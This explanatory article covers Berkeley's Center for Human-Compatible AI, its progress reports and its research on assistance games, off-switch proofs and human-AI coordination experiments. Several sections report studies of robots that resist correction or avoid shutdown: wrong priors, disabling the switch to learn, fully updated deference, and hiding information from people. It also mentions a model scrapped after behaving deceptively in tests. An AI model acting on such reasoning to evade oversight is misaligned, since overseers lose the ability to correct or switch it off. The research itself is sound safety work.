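# The Center for Human-Compatible AI: its progress reports and research record

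## What the reports contain and how they changed

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research center at the University of California, Berkeley. Its members study how people can keep control of AI systems, including future systems that may make better decisions than people do. The center opened in August 2016 with the computer scientist Stuart Russell as its founder and director (CHAI, *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Russell was already well known as a co-author of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which Conn's *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) described as the standard textbook for AI students.

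Seven other professors joined him as co-investigators: Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Tom Griffiths at Berkeley; Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell; and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at the University of Michigan. Cornell and Michigan became CHAI's two branches. TerraSwarm, a research program that was funding other work by one of them, named all seven professors that week in a notice, *PI Pieter Abeel Co-Principal Investigator for New Center for Human-Compatible Aritificial Intelligence* (2016).

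Russell and his staff published three progress reports between September 2020 and May 2023. The reports mostly list papers, graduates, talks and meetings, but these lists make little sense to a reader who doesn't know the argument CHAI's founders were making about how people build AI.

### The standard model and CHAI's alternative

Reinforcement learning is a common way of training AI. An agent (a program or robot that chooses actions) tries things out and receives a number, the reward, for how well it is doing. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Somebody has to define the reward beforehand, and nothing in the training penalizes the agent for damage that the reward leaves out.

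Russell (2020), in *Progress Report*, calls the broader habit behind this the "standard model". Engineers build a machine to pursue a fixed objective and assume they know that objective completely and correctly. His main example is the software that chooses what people see on social media. A company sets it to maximize "engagement", and the software finds whatever keeps people clicking. Russell blames such systems for a drift toward extremes that has damaged civility and perhaps political stability, though he cites no study for this.

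CHAI's "new model" rests on three principles. The machine's objective is to help people realize the future they prefer. The machine is explicitly uncertain about what those preferences are. Human behavior provides evidence about them. Under these principles, software that picks news articles would treat a click as weak evidence of what the reader wants, since people also click out of habit or anger. It would continue to consider several explanations for the click and look for better evidence, for instance by asking the reader.

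In the new model, the machine keeps receiving information about people's preferences while it runs, instead of only once, at design time, as in the standard model. Russell calls the new model "strictly more general" than the old one, which is fair as far as the definitions go, because a machine that is certain of its objective is the extreme case of one that is uncertain. He also expects machines of the new kind to be cautious, to defer to people and to let people switch them off. He adds that they are "provably beneficial" under some conditions, meaning that a mathematical proof shows that they serve human preferences if those conditions hold.

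### Which reports exist

The 2020 report is dated September 30, has 38 pages and covers CHAI's first four years. *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) has 17 pages and covers July 2020 to December 2021. The most recent, *CHAI Progress Report May 2022* (Russell, 2023), is a web page with counts for May 2022 through April 2023.

There is no sign of an earlier or later report. Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* covers 2016 to 2018 in enough detail to record a logo change, but it lists no progress report. In August 2026, the report page on CHAI's website still had the 2023 text. In December 2026, the site's menu listed only that report under "Annual Reports", and the first items on the news page were from early 2025.

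CHAI's researchers kept working in the meantime. CHAI's news items from 2024 include a paper on AI systems whose users' preferences change, or that can influence those preferences. Its items from around the start of 2025 include two papers on agents that ask for help when they are unsure. The center held its annual workshop in June 2026. But no summary from CHAI covers its output after spring 2023.

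### What the 2020 report contains

The 2020 report is by far the richest of the three. It centers on a list of fourteen "specific outputs" from the Berkeley group. Two books by Russell come first: *Human Compatible* (2019), which presented the argument to general readers, and the fourth edition of the textbook. The report then includes lengthy praise for *Human Compatible* from three Turing Award winners and a Nobel laureate. CHAI was funded mainly by gifts, so donors were presumably among the intended readers.

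The next six items all build on one idea, the assistance game, in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing them in advance. They include:

- cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the original mathematical form of the game, from 2016;
- the off-switch game, a small model of whether a machine that is unsure of a person's preferences will let the person switch it off;
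- inverse reward design, in which the machine treats the reward that its designer wrote as a noisy clue to the reward the designer meant, reliable mainly in situations like those it met in training;
- assistance games with more realistic people, who teach, make mistakes and decide less than rationally;
- studies of what goes wrong when the machine's model of the person is itself mistaken;
- a unifying theory that treats many existing methods of learning preferences as special cases of the assistance game.

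The other six are more varied. One line of work concerns parties with different beliefs who must share control of a single AI system. It extends a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi on combining individual preferences into a collective one. Andrew Critch, CHAI's first research scientist, proved that two programs with limited computing power can cooperate by inspecting each other, without getting stuck in an endless regress of "I will if you will". He and David Krueger also wrote ARCHES, a long survey that relates 29 research directions to the risk of human extinction. The survey introduces "prepotence", a property weaker than superintelligence. In their view, an AI system is likely to reach prepotence earlier, and prepotence would be enough to pose an existential threat.

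Another paper argues that a machine can learn something about people's preferences from its surroundings alone, before it has watched anyone act, because people have already shaped the world to suit themselves. An unbroken vase in a busy room, for example, suggests that the people there take care not to break it. The remaining two items are *The Alignment Problem*, a book by the CHAI affiliate Brian Christian, and an attack on game-playing agents that had looked robust.

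Russell and his staff are fairly open about limits. They call the off-switch result a partial solution, because a machine that has wrongly become certain of human preferences can still resist being switched off. They describe the whole program as being in its first phase. They also think it unlikely that the AI community will give up the standard model until somebody shows that the new one works in practice. The section "Future plans" follows from that, and it amounts to these promises:

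- Work out the basic theory of assistance games, including how an assistant should act when it is much less capable than the person or much more so, and whether some universal starting assumption about preferences can prevent the kind of false certainty just described.
- Develop a theory of "embedded agency", meaning agents that are part of the world they act on and can therefore tamper with their own sensors, ideally together with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley.
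- Study cooperation among AI systems that different people design independently.
- Rebuild search, game-playing, planning, reinforcement learning and other branches of AI so that they allow for uncertain objectives, and show that the new model yields better products. Candidates were recommender systems (software that chooses which posts, videos or articles each user sees), digital assistants, household robots, financial advisers and design tools.
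- Work with philosophers and social scientists on how to weigh many people's preferences against each other, on better models of how people decide, and on preferences that change. The simplest version of the new model assumes stable preferences, and Russell notes that this could produce machines that freely alter what people want.
- Expand modestly in PhD students and interns, offer more graduate courses, start an online seminar series across research centers, and stay engaged with policymaking in the European Union.

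### The counts

The two later reports have headline figures in their introductions. The 2020 report has none, so its row in the table comes from its appendix of publications and from scattered remarks.

| Report | Period | Papers | PhDs completed | New people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | 2016 to September 2020 | no total; 183 entries in the appendix | no total; profiles of four recent or imminent graduates | no total; 6 PhD students in fall 2020 |
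| April 2022 | July 2020 to December 2021 (18 months) | 54 | 6 | 1 postdoc, 8 affiliates, 8 graduate students |
| May 2023 | May 2022 to April 2023 (12 months) | 32 | 4 | 3 postdocs, 4 affiliates, 2 graduate students |

The 2022 report counts 54 papers, or 3.0 a month, and the 2023 report counts 32, or 2.7 a month. The slight decline probably means nothing, because the first figure covers "CHAI researchers" and the second only "CHAI student researchers", a narrower group. It is also unclear from the 2023 list which papers make up the 32. The list has forty entries, excluding press articles. Only eleven are under "Graduate Students", although students also wrote many of the papers listed under Russell's name. Six entries belong to Tom Lenaerts, a Brussels professor who had become a CHAI affiliate, and one of those six has authors but no title.

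The totals also contain repeats. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* appears twice in the 2022 list and again in the 2023 list, after a journal had published it. The 2023 list also has two entries for the paper on beating Go programs and two for a paper on recommender systems. The 2022 total of 54 includes the repeat, two doctoral theses, two opinion pieces on autonomous weapons and a report for the World Economic Forum. Removing those six items leaves 48, or 2.7 a month, the same rate as in 2023. The match is partly luck, since the 2023 figure would need the same correction.

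Judging by the appendix, CHAI produced nearly four publications a month in the first four years, but the appendix is also the most inclusive list. It includes work by the Cornell and Michigan groups, several books, a patent application, and a paper on auctions from 2012, four years before CHAI existed.

The PhD column also needs a correction. The 2022 report lists six graduates but has only five new PhDs, because Karthika Mohan, who went to Oregon State University, had finished a postdoc, as the report later makes clear.

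### Copied text and wrong dates

Pages 3 to 5 of the 2022 report repeat the opening of the 2020 report almost word for word. They introduce the report as an account of CHAI's "first four years", although the center was well into its sixth. The headcount is also unchanged, at 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliates, around 30 other researchers and 5 staff, although a few pages later the report lists eight new affiliates and eight new graduate students. The opening refers readers to a "Future Plans" section for open problems, but the report has no such section. Someone did review the text, since the footnote on the numbered references has a few added words directing readers to the 2020 report, but the phrase "graduate source", evidently a typo for "graduate course", remains in the description of a class Russell co-taught.

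The reports' periods and dates are also inconsistent. The first two reports both cover July to September 2020, and no report covers January to April 2022. The 2022 report is dated April 2022 but gives August of that year as the month when Jonathan Stray, a scientist, started full-time. Two sentences later it gives April, as does the 2023 report. The 2023 report is dated May 31 but describes a workshop of June 16 to 18 in the past tense and mentions enthusiastic feedback. Its introduction says the US Supreme Court has already ruled in a case about recommendation algorithms, but a later passage calls the same case "upcoming".

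These slips look like the result of busy people updating an old file, not an attempt to mislead. The papers are real and easy to look up. But the headline counts are too imprecise to compare productivity between periods. The 2022 report also reuses its statement of purpose from 2020, so it is not evidence of what CHAI's leaders thought about their program in 2022. The reports therefore show the agenda at only two points, September 2020 and May 2023.

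### From one theory to five themes

The 2020 report centers on the assistance game, which formalizes the three principles, is the subject of six of the fourteen outputs, and comes first in the plans. Work on the robustness of AI systems appears under "other research outputs", and recommender systems are one of several areas where the theory might prove useful.

By 2023, assistance games are one of five themes, alongside recommender systems, adversarial robustness (how to break AI systems, and how to build ones that are harder to break), cooperation among several agents, and social impacts. Assistance games are also defined more loosely, as being about how AI systems can best learn from human instruction, "especially imperfect human instructions". That definition would cover a good deal of ordinary machine learning. The three principles and the phrase "standard model" no longer appear.

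CHAI still aims for provable benefit, but the meaning has changed somewhat. The proofs in the 2020 report concern a machine's relation to human preferences. They show that, under certain assumptions, the machine will defer to people or allow itself to be switched off. In his 2023 report, Russell calls for proof that a system "will work across a wide range of both expected and unexpected situations", which is closer to what engineers do when they verify aircraft software. CHAI's first government-funded workshop, in October 2022, fits this change, as its participants included specialists in formal methods, programming languages and safety engineering. The two aims are compatible, but a proof that a program meets its specification doesn't show whether the specification captures what people want, which was the question CHAI's founders started from.

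Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, account for much of the new tone. The 2020 report's account of CHAI's research does not include them. The 2023 report's introduction describes the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a turning point and a reason for CHAI to give more attention to regulation. The report later gives a long, dated list of Russell's meetings with officials. CHAI's research had not yet shifted as much as the introduction suggests, since only one of the forty entries in the publication list mentions language models in its title.

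The change was smaller than a comparison of the two introductions suggests. The 2020 plans already included cooperation among AI systems, recommender systems and work with the social sciences, and the attacks on game-playing agents had begun before then. The biggest change was that assistance games, which had been the frame for everything else, became one project among several. They have roughly the same place today. The call for posters for CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) lists "Human-AI collaboration and assistance games" as one of fifteen suggested topics, along with language-model safety, interpretability and formal verification. On its home page in November 2026, CHAI still described itself as a lab "devoted to re-founding AI on provably beneficial principles".

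## Proofs about machines that are unsure what people want

Russell's claim that machines that are unsure what people want let people switch them off comes from a theorem about a very small game. The game is a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the original form of the assistance game.

### One reward, known to one player

In inverse reinforcement learning, the older method that CIRL extends, a program watches someone act, assumes that the person acts well, and infers what reward would explain the behavior. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two flaws in using this method to give a robot the right goals. A robot that adopts the reward it infers from a coffee drinker will try to get coffee for itself. Also, someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because they won't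 take the time to show the robot where the spare coffee is.

Their remedy was to treat the person and the robot as two players in one game, which consists of:

- a set of states that the world can be in;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot;
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
- a reward that depends on the state, both actions and a parameter θ, which stands for the human's preferences;
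- a prior, meaning the probabilities of each starting state and each θ;
- a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

The human learns the reward parameter θ at the start, while the robot knows only the prior over θ. At each step, both see the state, act, and see each other's action. Both receive the same reward, but the robot can't observe it and has to estimate it from the human's behavior.

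The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach, as an example in the paper shows. A person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52, a person ignoring the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot expecting such behavior would conclude that θ is above one half, probably well above, and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, and the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent, it makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she gives up 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's.

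Finding the best pair of policies for two players with private information is usually impractical, since the known methods take doubly exponential time. CIRL is easier because the only private information is θ, the human's preferences. The two players' problem can therefore be treated as the problem of a single coordinator who sees only what both players see. Before each move, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule of the form "if your preferences are these, do this". Because the coordinator doesn't know θ, it faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for one decision-maker with partial information. The hidden state is the world state together with θ. Each human action is evidence about θ, because the rule would have prescribed different actions for different preferences. The robot can therefore act optimally while tracking only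 the current state and the probabilities it assigns to values of θ.

The reduced problem is still large because the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of possible preferences, as Malik and colleagues explain in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). With five human actions and ten possible values of θ, the coordinator has 5¹⁰ rules to choose from at every step, or nearly ten million. The optimal pair also depends on the players agreeing on their policies before the game starts, which real people and robots won't have done.

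### A written reward as evidence

Engineers usually write a reward down instead of demonstrating it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the same reasoning to written rewards. It assumes that a designer is likely to choose a reward that produces good behavior, as judged by the true reward, in the setting where she trains the robot. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the one she wrote.

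In one example, a designer trains a robot on maps of dirt and grass, and the robot later encounters lava. Because the training maps had no lava, a reward that penalizes lava heavily would have produced the same behavior on them as one that ignores it. The reward the designer wrote is therefore no evidence about whether the designer wants the robot to avoid lava, and the robot remains unsure.

A robot that is uncertain about its reward can still enter the lava, because a robot that maximizes its expected reward acts exactly as if the average of the possible rewards were the true one. So the researchers had the robot plan for the worst of the rewards it considered plausible, and it then mostly avoided the lava. But such a robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, like a giant pot of gold. The method also works only if the prior gives some weight to the true reward, or to something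 close to it.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes a game in which a robot is considering one action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot does better by leaving the switch alone, even though it believes the action is probably good.

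If the human gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whichever answer is right, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is more than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4. More generally, as long as the robot thinks the action is more likely good than bad, it should wait only if the human's error rate is lower than the probability that the action is bad.

| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting, human never errs | Waiting, human errs 5% of the time | Waiting is better if the error rate is below |
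|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 | never |

The main theorem covers the column with no human error. Whatever the robot believes, waiting for a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. A corollary covers the bottom row, where the robot is certain of the human's preferences. That robot gains nothing by waiting, and does worse by waiting if the human ever errs.

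The human's choice has to depend on what the action is worth to her. If a random event such as a lightning strike pressed the switch, waiting would be a gamble between acting and being off, and could never beat the better of the two.

People make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and the paper also models this, for a robot whose beliefs follow a bell curve. The robot's incentive to wait is then a first term minus a second. The first is the variance of the robot's belief, multiplied by how sharply the human's approval rises with the value of the action. The second is the size of the robot's average estimate, multiplied by the probability that the human overrules it. For a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, the first term is small because the car knows what to do and the toddler doesn't, and the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the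 Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) later extended the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that five statistics determine what the robot does.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), by Milli and other CHAI researchers, concerns the same trade-off. In Russell's summary, robots perform best when they are neither perfectly obedient nor perfectly obstinate, so economic pressure tends to produce systems that sometimes ignore their users. Commercial incentives can therefore make robots less likely to accept being switched off, even if companies adopt CHAI's model.

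### Wrong starting beliefs

The game does not ensure that a robot in the bottom row of the table is right, an objection Ryan Carey made in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). According to the summary in *The Veto Variable* (2026), a robot with a wrong prior about people's values or rationality can resist correction even within the framework meant to prevent this.

More evidence may not help, because Bayes' rule multiplies prior probabilities by the strength of the evidence. A preference that starts with zero probability stays at zero however much people protest. If the robot's model allows for human error, the robot will attribute the protests to error. Its estimate of the human's error rate then rises, and it has even less reason to wait.

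Russell conceded this in 2020, when he proposed looking for a "universal prior" that rules out nothing people might want. He asked whether computers could use such a prior, and whether a weak prior that is safe would have to be less useful than a strong one. The finding that excess uncertainty makes a robot less useful suggests this trade-off is real.

### Nothing left to learn

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised a related problem, "fully updated deference", which Scott Alexander discussed in a 2022 essay on CHAI. A robot defers because it can learn from the human's decision. Once it has learned all it can, it no longer has that reason to defer, even if it is still unsure what people want.

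The running example shows two ways this can happen. In the first, the robot can find out whether the action is good by reading the person's messages. It could disable the switch, read them, and act only if the action is good. That plan is worth 6, the same as waiting for someone who never errs and 1 more than waiting for someone who errs 10% of the time. In the second, the robot has read everything, still puts the chance that the action is good at 60%, and knows that the person has no further information. Her answer therefore gives the robot no evidence about the action. If she approves half the time, waiting is worth 1 and acting is worth 2.

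Hadfield-Menell and colleagues anticipated the first case. They call it an important limitation that the robot's only source of information is the human's decision, and say that a robot with other sources might disable the off switch, learn, and then decide. Eight years later, CHAI researchers Garber, Subramani and colleagues proved a general version in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). If an AI system observes everything the human observes, there is an optimal plan in which it never waits for her decision.

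In these models, a robot that knows what a person wants and everything she knows will choose at least as well as she would, so it isn't a failure if the robot doesn't defer to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that a robot can have reason to defer even when it knows her preferences exactly, because she may know a crucial fact about the world that it doesn't.

The defense is sound if the model is right, but people want an off switch largely in case the model is wrong. Full updating is most dangerous when combined with Carey's problem, because the robot then learns all it can, settles on the wrong preferences and stops deferring to people.

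Another response is to stop relying on uncertainty to produce deference. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Critch and Krueger treat deference as a separate research direction and define it so that it can apply even when a system believes it understands better than people do. They also warn that too much deference could lead to catastrophic errors. *The Veto Variable* describes a similar proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, based on the unproven hypothesis that training can reward deference and penalize avoiding shutdown until accepting correction becomes a stable trait.

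### Misleading answers

The philosopher Sven Neth presented a further critique at a CHAI workshop and later published it as *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025). The paper gives two reasons why an uncertain robot might not defer.

The stronger one is that people's answers can mislead. A robot is considering booking a hotel for Alice, which could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 40.5 if Alice always answers correctly, but if she errs more than about 1.2% of the time, booking without asking is better. That threshold is far below the 10% chance that she would dislike the hotel, because a mistaken refusal loses 45 on average, while an unwanted booking loses only 5.

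The 2016 paper already allowed for human error. Neth adds that for any error rate above zero, a robot can be confident enough to stop asking. He also distinguishes deferring, which requires the robot to obey the answer, from learning, which lets it hear "no" and book anyway. If Alice errs 2% of the time, this robot would book whatever she said.

Neth's other reason is that a robot may not value information at all. The off-switch theorem resembles a 1967 result by the statistician I. J. Good, that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility. Good's proof assumes the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case can prefer not to have the information. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a real machine should not be certain that it will update correctly.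 This argument is weaker because it shows that such an agent would refuse information in some situations, but not that those situations are common. One of Neth's referees suggested not building agents with unusual attitudes to risk. Neth replied that many people have such attitudes and may want their machines to share them.

Another referee objected that a robot with good reason to distrust an answer shouldn't obey it. Neth accepts this for a robot with a reasonable prior. But CHAI's researchers wanted deference because nobody can write down the right reward, and he presumes that writing down the right prior is just as hard. His presumption seems too strong, since a prior can include the truth without singling it out, which a fixed reward can't do. But if people make mistakes, the robot's prior must also give the truth enough weight. With a 5% error rate, the robot in the table waits if it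 is 90% confident but not if it is 99% confident.

Neth still likes the idea of teaching machines as they go along but thinks it needs firmer foundations. Strong assumptions about the machine yield interesting guarantees that may not apply to real systems, and assumptions weak enough to apply widely prove little.

### When neither side sees everything

The original theorem also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber and colleagues dropped this assumption and found that a robot may avoid shutdown even when it shares the goals of a perfectly rational human.

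In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI assistant doesn't. The assistant knows whether the code for the job is of the older or the newer kind, and she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (computer crashes) |
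| Version 2.0 | −1 (files stay) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best rule is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average of 1. The two do better, with an average of 7/4, if the assistant runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code. Part of the gain comes from the fact that the person can infer from the question that the code is new. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) develops a similar idea, treating the whole off-switch problem as a game in which each player's moves give the other information.

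Giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant asks about both kinds of code if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If the human sees the full number, the value of the best plan rises from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant runs one kind of code without asking. Letting the two communicate can have the same effect. In one construction, the assistant goes from always asking to almost never asking when it is allowed one more message.

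These plans are by definition the best for the human, but Garber and colleagues argue that the payoff in such a model rarely includes everything a person cares about. They consider a machine that avoids shutdown to maximize an incomplete payoff a real concern, though they don't know how often cases like theirs arise in practice.

A companion result concerns what the human is allowed to see. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, asked whether an assistant that fully shares a person's goals would ever choose an action that shows her less than an otherwise equivalent one. It would, for three reasons:

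- The choice of what to hide can communicate something more important that only the assistant knows.
- If the person simply picks whatever is best for her at that moment, hiding something can work as a question about her preferences. This incentive disappears if she plays optimally or can tell the assistant what she wants.
- If she makes more mistakes when she has more information, hiding some of it makes her decision easier.

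Emmons and colleagues also prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere, though the person and the assistant may have to use an unnatural code. A person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world, which is why the paper calls the behavior interference and not deception. Letting each side have private observations makes the model more realistic but harder to solve. CIRL's shortcut no longer applies, and finding the best policies is as hard as in the general two-player problem.

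### The questions of 2020

In his 2020 plan, Russell asked whether assistance games have a separation principle, a theorem that would let engineers design a machine's perception and its decision-making separately. If they do, he also wanted to know whether better perception always helps. Garber and colleagues partly answer this second question for off-switch games. They show that more information never lowers the payoff if both sides play optimally, but can lower it if the human gets the information and ignores what the assistant's question reveals. This result falls well short of a general separation principle. On the universal prior, Neth's critique shows that the choice of prior was still in dispute in 2025.

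The main theorem about machines that serve many people predates Russell's plan. Harsanyi had shown that a fair compromise between people who share the same beliefs gives each person's preferences a fixed weight. In their 2018 work on negotiable reinforcement learning, Nishant Desai, Critch and Russell showed that if the people have different beliefs, the weights should shift over time toward those whose predictions come true. Each party accepts this in advance because each expects to be right. The theorem does not settle how to set the starting weights or how to compare one person's preferences with another's. Russell's plan includes the second problem.

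In 2024, Micah Carroll and other CHAI researchers compared eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences can change, including through a machine's influence. Each definition either permitted influence that people wouldn't want or made the machine too cautious to be useful.

Russell told The Information in October 2026 that perfect alignment is unattainable. The interview, published as *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, followed OpenAI's decision to scrap a model that had behaved deceptively in tests. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he regrets introducing the term "value alignment" in 2014 because it leads people to think that the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want. He also rejected the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run.

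Both views fit CHAI's new model, but they make the objection about priors harder to dismiss. If nobody can specify human preferences exactly, nobody can check whether a machine's prior matches them. The theorems guarantee deference only if the machine's uncertainty is large enough relative to the mistakes people make.

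## Experiments and field studies

The theorems assume that the machine has a good model of how people behave. In 2019 CHAI's researchers used a cooking game to test how much that matters.

### Cooking with a stranger

Programs often learn two-player games by self-play, or playing against copies of themselves. This works well in competitive games like Go, where a human opponent's mistakes only help the program. In a cooperative game, both players share the reward, so an unexpected mistake by one lowers the reward for both. A program that has only played with itself may also develop habits that no human partner would recognize.

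In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks earn 20 points each time they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it. The researchers recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens, split the recordings in half, and trained one program on each half to imitate the players. They trained a new agent with one imitator as its partner, and used the other to stand in for a human during testing.

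The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves but struggled to match even a plain imitator when paired with the stand-in. The agent trained with a human model did much better. In a further test, 60 people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. The overall difference was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people adapted to the self-play agents, for instance by learning to keep out of their way.

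A wrong human model can also do harm. A planning program that relied entirely on one imitator's predictions got stuck in loops when the team paired it with the other imitator. Another possible explanation for the main result is that practicing with an erratic partner helps simply because the agent meets more situations. Carroll and his co-authors thought this unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

Scores against simulated people are an incomplete test because the simulations don't cover the range of what people did. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows this by comparing them with the original recordings in three of the kitchens. Later Overcooked studies have therefore continued to recruit real players, including *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) and *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training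 and Generative Models* (2025), the second of which had 40 participants.

### Building a house without seeing the plan

In an assistance game, only the human knows the goal, whereas in Overcooked both cooks know it. For years researchers could solve assistance games only when there were fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) solved one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

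In a game based on Minecraft, an assistant helps a person build a house from a blueprint that only the person can see. The world is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and the assistant has over 20,000 possible actions, though most are invalid at any moment. Both players gain a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Early in training the assistant's guesses were mostly wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. The team then adapted AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by searching through possible moves. Such a search needs to know what each move leads to and what it is worth. In an assistance game both depend on a goal the assistant can't see, so AssistanceZero learns to predict them:

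1. A neural network takes in the history of the game and makes four predictions: which actions look promising, how much reward is still to come, what type of block belongs at each location, and what the person will do next.
2. A tree search uses these predictions to simulate sequences of actions, and chooses one.
3. The assistant plays many games this way with a simulated person.
4. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's choices, the rewards that followed, the true blueprints and the person's actual moves. The cycle then repeats.

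The simulated person had to be realistic, so the team recorded 18 sessions with five human builders and compared eight models of them. Models based on near-optimal play built much faster than people and predicted their moves badly. Models that only imitated people predicted moves well but built too slowly. A model that combined imitation with planning came closest to human behavior overall, and the team used it for the main comparison.

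That comparison included two alternatives whose training was modeled on how companies train language models. One learned to predict a builder's next actions, much as a code-completion tool predicts code. The other had further training to imitate an expert human assistant.

| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share built by the assistant | Helpfulness rated by real players (1 to 5) |
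|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | none | not applicable |
| Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% | not tested |
| Imitation of an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | not tested | not tested | not tested | 4.0 |

For the ratings, each participant built the same house five times, once for practice and then alone and with each of three assistants in random order. People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

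This is the best evidence so far that assistance games can work outside toy problems, and it comes partly from real people. The comparison with imitation is less decisive, because the imitator had only about nine sessions of expert help to copy, while AssistanceZero practiced at length with the true blueprints as feedback. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare AssistanceZero with full reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give the kind of answers people rate highly, because RLHF is hard to apply to single moves in a building game. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as the training houses, so its prior was roughly right by construction, and the experiment doesn't test what happens when the prior is misspecified.

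### Knowing when to ask

An uncertain machine should ask for help when needed, so it must be able to detect when that is. One danger is goal misgeneralization, where an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one only in training. Trinh and other CHAI researchers studied whether asking for help reduces this problem. CHAI summarizes their answer as "mostly yes", with "substantial weaknesses" in the current methods.

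*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reported a larger test. A "novice" agent faced tasks that differed from its training, such as larger mazes, harder video-game levels and blocks in new colors. At each step, a separate rule decided whether the novice or an expert program would act, with a penalty for each use of the expert. The rule had to be learned without access to the expert or the new tasks. The team compared 23 ways of learning it in 19 environments.

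No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking at random, at a well-chosen frequency, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. To find out what was missing, the researchers trained rules with access to the test conditions, which a real agent wouldn't have. These rules did substantially better in 10 environments, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

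In the same experiments, across 15 environments, rules for asking for help worked better when they could use the raw scene than when they relied only on the novice's internal signals, such as how confident it was in its next action. Danesh and colleagues conclude that an agent trained only to work alone doesn't acquire useful, easily extracted information about its own uncertainty. This supports CHAI's view that uncertainty has to be part of the design. It also means that giving an existing agent a rule for asking may not achieve much. However, the experts were all programs. Human experts would be less consistent, and the value of their time would vary.

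### Language-model assistants

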